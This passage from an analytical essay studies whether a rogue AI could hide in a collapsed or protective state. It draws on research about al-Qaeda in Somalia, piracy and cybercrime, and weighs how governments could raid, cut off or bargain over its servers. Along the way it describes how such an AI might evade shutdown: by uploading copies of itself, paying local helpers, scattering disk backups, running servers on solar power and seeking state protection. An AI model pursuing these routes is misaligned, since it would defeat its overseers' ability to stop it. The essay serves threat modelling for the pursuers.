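Legal cooperation would be even slower. Pedro Ernesto Alonso de los Reyes, a Mexican charged over the North Korean scheme in January 2025, was in Dutch custody and still awaiting extradition to the United States in May 2026, even though the Netherlands is an American ally with well-functioning courts. In the warehouse's town, nobody could arrest a helper and hold him for extradition.

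A recognised government might approve a foreign raid on a town it doesn't control the same day it is asked, since it would lose little by doing so. But its consent may not be enough to get foreign forces in. If the government still has an army, it could send its own troops, as Myanmar's did to the KK Park scam compound. Otherwise the foreigners need either the agreement of whichever militia holds the area or enough force to enter without it.

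Paying the militia might be the fastest option, since its men could walk to the warehouse and turn off the generators within the hour. But they would then have the servers and the copy of the AI on them, so the danger might not fall much. Offering a reward for information carries less risk. If a helper earns $100 a month, a $5 million reward is more than 4,000 years' wages, though he would first have to hear about the offer and realise that it applied to his employer.

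Neighbouring states can do most at their own borders, where they don't need anyone's consent. They can inspect freight, stop a helper who tries to cross with a disk, and limit diesel exports. But limiting diesel would hurt the clinic long before it stopped a warehouse with a full tank. Entering the town is much harder for a neighbour, particularly if it has backed one side in the civil war and residents would see its police as invaders.

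Outsiders would also have trouble coordinating the satellite shutoff with the soldiers' arrival. If the satellite operator turned off the dish first, the AI could no longer send out a copy of itself, but it would know somebody had found it. It could tell a helper to take a disk home before the soldiers arrived. If the operator waited for the soldiers, the link would stay open, and the AI could upload a complete copy of itself in less than two days. Police in a functioning town could avoid both problems by waiting outside the door while the operator turned off the dish, then going in a minute later.

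An air strike would avoid much of the delay, but it could kill the helpers and anyone else nearby. It would also destroy the disks and delivery notes, which offer the best chance of learning whether someone had already taken a copy home.

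## Do collapsed states make good hideouts?

Research on terrorists, pirates and online criminals gives reasons to doubt that a collapsed state attracts everyone who wants to hide. No rogue AI is known to have hidden anywhere, so these groups are the nearest evidence, although their needs differ from an AI's. People on both sides of the argument can assume that collapsed states are attractive hideouts and disagree only about how far foreign companies can make up for the missing police.

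### Al-Qaeda's trouble in Somalia

In January 1993, Mohammed Atef, a senior al-Qaeda commander, chose a team of veterans to look for a military base that could replace Afghanistan. Somalia looked promising because its central government had collapsed two years earlier. Twelve senior members travelled in small groups from Pakistan through Kenya and began setting up training camps with al-Itihaad al-Islamiya, a Somali Islamist group.

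*Al-Qa'ida's (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, traces the mission through 27 internal documents that American forces later captured. Somalis extorted money from the newcomers and betrayed them, and clan conflicts they didn't understand caught them up. Their supply lines were long and unsafe, and they lacked communications equipment and money. The area around Lu'uq suited a training camp because it had so little government, but its infrastructure was so poor that the camp had almost no military use. After about 18 months, the mission had achieved none of its main aims.

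Al-Qaeda did better in Kenya than in neighbouring Somalia. Kenya had basic infrastructure and relative stability, but its police could do little to stop the group. Kenya also had a recognised government, so foreign forces couldn't simply come in after al-Qaeda as they could in Somalia. Between August 1996 and January 1997, Ethiopia crushed al-Itihaad in Somalia with a series of raids on its bases, including the one at Lu'uq.

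The documents come from men who had reason to blame Somalia for their own failure, but some wider data support their account. *State Failure and Transnational Terrorism* (George, 2018) compared countries from 1995 to 2013 and found that failed states did not attract foreign terrorists. Ken Menkhaus, a specialist on Somalia, argues that terrorist networks thrive in weak "quasi-states", and that outsiders who try to rebuild a collapsed country may create one.

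Menkhaus and Boucek (2010) concluded that Somalia was not a particularly attractive home for al-Qaeda's main leaders, but that al-Shabaab, a local group, had shown it could wage war outside the country.

### What pirates can do in each kind of state

Pirates can make money from a hijacked ship by holding the crew for ransom or by selling the ship and its cargo. Ransom negotiations take a long time but need little more than a stretch of coast where nobody will interrupt them. Selling stolen cargo requires a port, transport and buyers.

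Hastings (2009), in *Geographies of state failure and sophistication in maritime piracy hijackings*, analysed a dataset of hijackings and examined cases in East Africa and South-East Asia closely. Pirates in failed states could spend time on kidnapping because they didn't have to worry about the police. Weak states, unlike failed ones, had the markets and transport needed to sell ships and cargo, and the more sophisticated attacks took place there.

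The same pattern appeared inside Somalia. According to Political Violence at Glance's *Measuring Weakness & Managing Piracy*, piracy took off in Puntland, where local rulers were stable and open to corruption, but did not thrive in Somaliland, where pirates couldn't corrupt the local authorities. The weak national government helped the pirates because nobody above the Puntland officials could punish them for protecting piracy.

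Stewart Patrick and Susan Rice ranked 141 developing countries by how well their governments provided security, legitimate institutions, a working economy and basic welfare. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Weak Links* (2011), Patrick examined whether the weakest of these countries were also the main sources of terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, crime, energy insecurity and disease.

The link between state weakness and crime was loose and varied by activity. Weak states ranked high for piracy, some kinds of drug production and as destinations for illegal arms. They had no obvious link to money laundering or human trafficking, and they played only a marginal part in cybercrime. Patrick's explanation is that criminals who sell to the world need banks, telephones and transport, which many of the weakest states lack. These criminals often prefer a country that appears to function but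 has officials they can bribe.

### Evidence that weakness helps

Other researchers have found that terrorists benefit from state failure. Piazza's *Incubators of Terror* (2008) studied 197 countries from 1973 to 2003 and found that chronically failing states were more likely to host groups that attacked abroad. Just Security's *Terrorism and the Threat of Weak States* summarises two newer studies of more than 600 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2016. Groups lasted longer where the state had collapsed. Each 1% of territory that a government lost was associated with a rise of about 1.7% a year in the lifespan of the groups based there. Groups in weak states also carried out more attacks at home and abroad.

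A successful terrorist group can weaken a state, so success and state weakness may be correlated even if weakness doesn't help the group. *Do Failed or Weak States Favor Resident Terrorist Groups' Survival?*, the study of lifespans, tries to avoid this problem by using natural disasters in ethnically divided countries as a source of state failure that terrorists didn't cause. The result held up, but a disaster might also help a group directly, for example by leaving more people desperate enough to join, so the method doesn't settle the question.

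Coggins (2015), in *Does State Failure Cause Terrorism?*, studied 153 countries from 1999 to 2008 and found that most failing and failed states were not especially prone to terrorism, but those at war or in political collapse were. Part of this pattern may reflect how attacks are classified. Patrick (2017), in *Civil Wars & Transnational Threats*, points out that official counts of terrorism often include attacks by insurgents fighting a civil war, so a country at war will appear to have many terrorists whether or not any of them came there to hide.

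The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the newer studies follow local groups, while al-Qaeda's team in Somalia came from outside. A local group has relatives, a language and a place in the clan system. The rogue AI in the warehouse would arrive with none of these, so al-Qaeda is the closer comparison at first. After paying the same families for several years, the AI might be more like a local group. It would also need far less from its neighbours than al-Qaeda did, because it wouldn't ask them to adopt its beliefs or fight for it.

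### Where cybercriminals work

Online criminals are a better comparison for a rogue AI in one respect, because they can attack a bank in one country from another. If they wanted a lack of police above all, many would presumably have moved to collapsed states.

Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, asked 92 professionals who investigate cybercrime where the offenders are. For each of five kinds of crime, such as ransomware attacks and online scams, the experts could name up to five countries. They rated each country's offenders from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill. A country's score out of 100 is:

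score = average rating × (nominations ÷ possible nominations) × 10

Russia came first in the 2021 survey with 58, followed by Ukraine (36), China (28), the United States (25) and Nigeria (21). Romania, North Korea, Britain, Brazil and India completed the top ten. None of the top 15 was a collapsed state. The survey was done before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the order may have changed.

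The score depends heavily on how many experts named a country. The experts rated Ghana's offenders about as highly as Romania's, at just over 7 out of 10, but Ghana scored less than 4 and Romania almost 15 because far fewer experts named Ghana. Only eight of the experts came from Africa. The index would miss criminals who had hidden so well in a collapsed state that investigators never heard of them. Still, at least one of the experts would probably have noticed if a large industry had grown up there.

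The machines cybercriminals use are also mostly in rich places. *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* mapped internet addresses linked to cybercrime and found most of them in high-income regions and few in most of Africa. These addresses often belong to hijacked computers, so they don't show where the criminals live. Bruce and colleagues quote an earlier researcher's example of an offender in Romania who controls hijacked computers in the United States and sends victims to fake websites hosted in China.

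A rogue AI could divide its work in the same way. It could run in a country with good electricity and pay people to work for it in the town, or it could run in the town and break into computers elsewhere. A collapsed state therefore needs to be useful for only one part of the operation.

### What carries over to an AI

These studies suggest a common explanation. Most illicit operations need electricity, transport, a way to move money and reliable protection. A state's collapse removes the police, but it may also remove much of what these operations need.

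An AI would face only some of the problems that wore down al-Qaeda's men in Somalia. It would have to keep its servers supplied and pay its helpers, but it wouldn't need to sleep in a safe house or travel past checkpoints, and nobody could kidnap it.

A rogue AI in a collapsed state would still need equipment there, and equipment attracts thieves. Even a militia that might not recognise an AI chip would see the value of a generator and diesel. The AI could pay for protection, as businesses in such places often do, but it might have to pay again if another group took control of the road into town. If the AI had a copy elsewhere, it would lose only a server in a robbery. If it had no copy, thieves could destroy it, or sell the server without knowing what was on it.

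The AI would also have to rely on its helpers. The Combating Terrorism Center says that terrorist leaders must delegate to followers who may steal money or ignore instructions. Checking up on followers takes more messages, which makes the leaders easier to find, and punishing them is risky. When an attack fails, the leaders may not know whether somebody cheated them or was unlucky.

An AI could watch its generators through cameras and fuel meters, so it would catch some kinds of cheating more easily than a terrorist leader could. It would have more trouble acting on what it found. If a helper sold the spare generator, the AI could stop his wages, but it couldn't sue him in a town with no court. If it hired an armed group to punish him, that group would have a reason to inspect the warehouse.

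### Large sites, small backups and physical work

How useful the town is depends on what the AI wants to do there. It might run a large amount of computing, keep a small backup, or hire people for work unrelated to its servers.

Large-scale computing is the least promising thing to hide in a collapsed state. The table applies the earlier power and diesel figures to sites of different sizes, with the illustrative assumption that one chip in ten fails each year.

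| H100s | Continuous power | Diesel per day | Failed chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 kW | 64 litres | About 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8,000 litres | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 80,000 litres | 1,000 |

Large generators burn somewhat less fuel for the same power, but cooling would add to the total. The largest site would need two or three road tankers of diesel every day, and someone would have to replace almost three chips a day. At $1 a litre, the diesel would cost about $29 million a year. Armed groups along the road would know about the convoys and want a share.

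The grid would not help a rogue AI much in most collapsed states. Roughly half of Somalis have electricity, and fewer than one in ten people in South Sudan do. Somali towns mostly buy their power from private companies with their own small networks. These companies might supply a single server, but they would struggle to add a customer that used 10 megawatts day and night.

Libya would be a more suitable hideout. It has oil, a national grid and heavily subsidised electricity, and cryptocurrency miners have run large unlicensed sites there during years when rival governments ruled the country. Libyan security forces have raided some of those sites. Enough of the state survives to supply power and carry out raids, so Libya is closer to the weak but working states that Patrick describes than to Somalia in 1993.

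A site with 1,000 chips is harder to rule out. It would need a fuel tanker only every four or five days, and the scam compounds in Myanmar show that a business under militia protection can keep running on generators. But those compounds developed beside the border with Thailand, a functioning country whose cables and shops were within reach, so an AI looking for a similar arrangement would probably prefer a site near the edge of a collapsed state to one deep inside it.

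A small backup avoids most of these problems. One server might not even need diesel, because it uses about 192 kilowatt-hours a day, which about 50 kilowatts of solar panels could produce in a sunny country. The panels would cover roughly 250 square metres, about the size of a warehouse roof, and the server would need batteries for the night. Using solar power would weaken the plan to stop the machines by cutting off the money for fuel. The largest site would need about 31 hectares of panels, which would be conspicuous.

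A copy on a disconnected disk needs no power, so it could be kept in a collapsed state, but an ordinary city may be a better place for it as long as nobody is searching. In a drawer in Paris or Chicago, the disk would be one of millions, and nobody would have a reason to look for it. The AI could also replace a helper more easily there, and the disk would be less likely to disappear because the family keeping it fled the fighting.

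A collapsed state is most useful to a rogue AI once governments are searching together, because the AI can keep a copy there that they can't reach even if they know where it is. If investigators found a list of the addresses where the AI kept six disks, police in five cities could collect theirs within a day, but nobody would be there to collect the sixth from a town in the collapsed state.

Physical work divides roughly as piracy does. A collapsed state suits long jobs that need few supplies, such as guarding stored equipment or refuelling generators, but is much less suitable for making anything complicated. The Council on Foreign Relations book gives the example of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani who ran an international market in nuclear technology. His network relied on Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey, which had factories able to make the parts but enforced their export controls poorly.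 An AI that wanted a laboratory or machine shop would have similar reasons to choose a middle-income country with skilled workers, reliable electricity and inspectors it could persuade to stay away.

The town's lack of police could still matter if the AI planned violence. George found that failed states suffered more logistically complex terrorist attacks, which he attributes to their weak counterterrorism. This seems to conflict with Hastings's finding that piracy was simpler in failed states, probably because pirates have to sell what they steal, while attackers only have to reach their target. If the AI wanted to hurt people in the town itself, it would need little of the infrastructure the town lacked.

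### A government that protects the AI

A functioning state might be a much better hideout than a collapsed one if its government wanted the AI to stay. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an escaped AI might already have "begged refuge in the datacenter of some rogue state" before its operators noticed. It also mentions smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers. The supplement is describing an AI smarter than any human. It gives no evidence that a government would agree to host one, and doesn't explain what the AI would promise in return.

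A rogue AI could offer to do things for a government, such as breaking into a rival's networks or helping to design weapons. To accept, the government would have to believe that it could control the AI. If it were right, the AI would no longer be rogue, and the problem would be a hostile state with a powerful weapon. Otherwise, the government would have given a rogue AI machines and electricity.

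Human groups have often depended on this kind of protection. Patrick argues that a government's attitude towards terrorists matters a great deal, citing the Taliban's support for al-Qaeda. Parts of Pakistan's government ignored several extremist groups while the country was officially an American ally. Bruce and colleagues warn that corrupt officials may protect criminals in some countries that rank high in their index.

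A protector could solve nearly all the problems an AI would face in the town. It could supply 10 megawatts from the grid, import spare parts through its own companies and provide a connection that no foreign satellite operator controls. Its police would keep investigators out. Foreign soldiers could raid a warehouse at fairly low risk in a place with no government, but attacking a data centre defended by an army could start a war.

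The pursuers would also gain, because they could bargain with a government that needs foreign banks and chips. Sudan welcomed al-Qaeda in the early 1990s. After militants tried to kill the Egyptian president in June 1995, Sudan began to face serious consequences for supporting such groups and became much more careful about which ones it helped. By 1996 Osama bin Laden had to leave.

Bin Laden went back to Afghanistan, where he found another protector and planned the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pressure on Sudan had forced al-Qaeda to move but had not destroyed it. An AI could move in less than an hour if a second government had a server ready.

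A state with its own data centres therefore looks like the more dangerous host, at least for an AI trying to run many copies of itself. But such an AI might not find a state willing to take it in. The government would risk its own networks as well as everyone else's, and its officials would know which building to cut off if they changed their minds.

A government may also protect an AI without deciding to. The Combating Terrorism Center noted that Kenya received substantial Western military aid because it had a terrorism problem, and that this aid might be worth more to the government than the tourism it lost. The center recommended tying aid to how hard a government tried to fight terrorism, regardless of the level of threat. A poor state that foreign governments paid to search for a rogue AI would have a similar incentive not to find it, since the payments might stop once it did.
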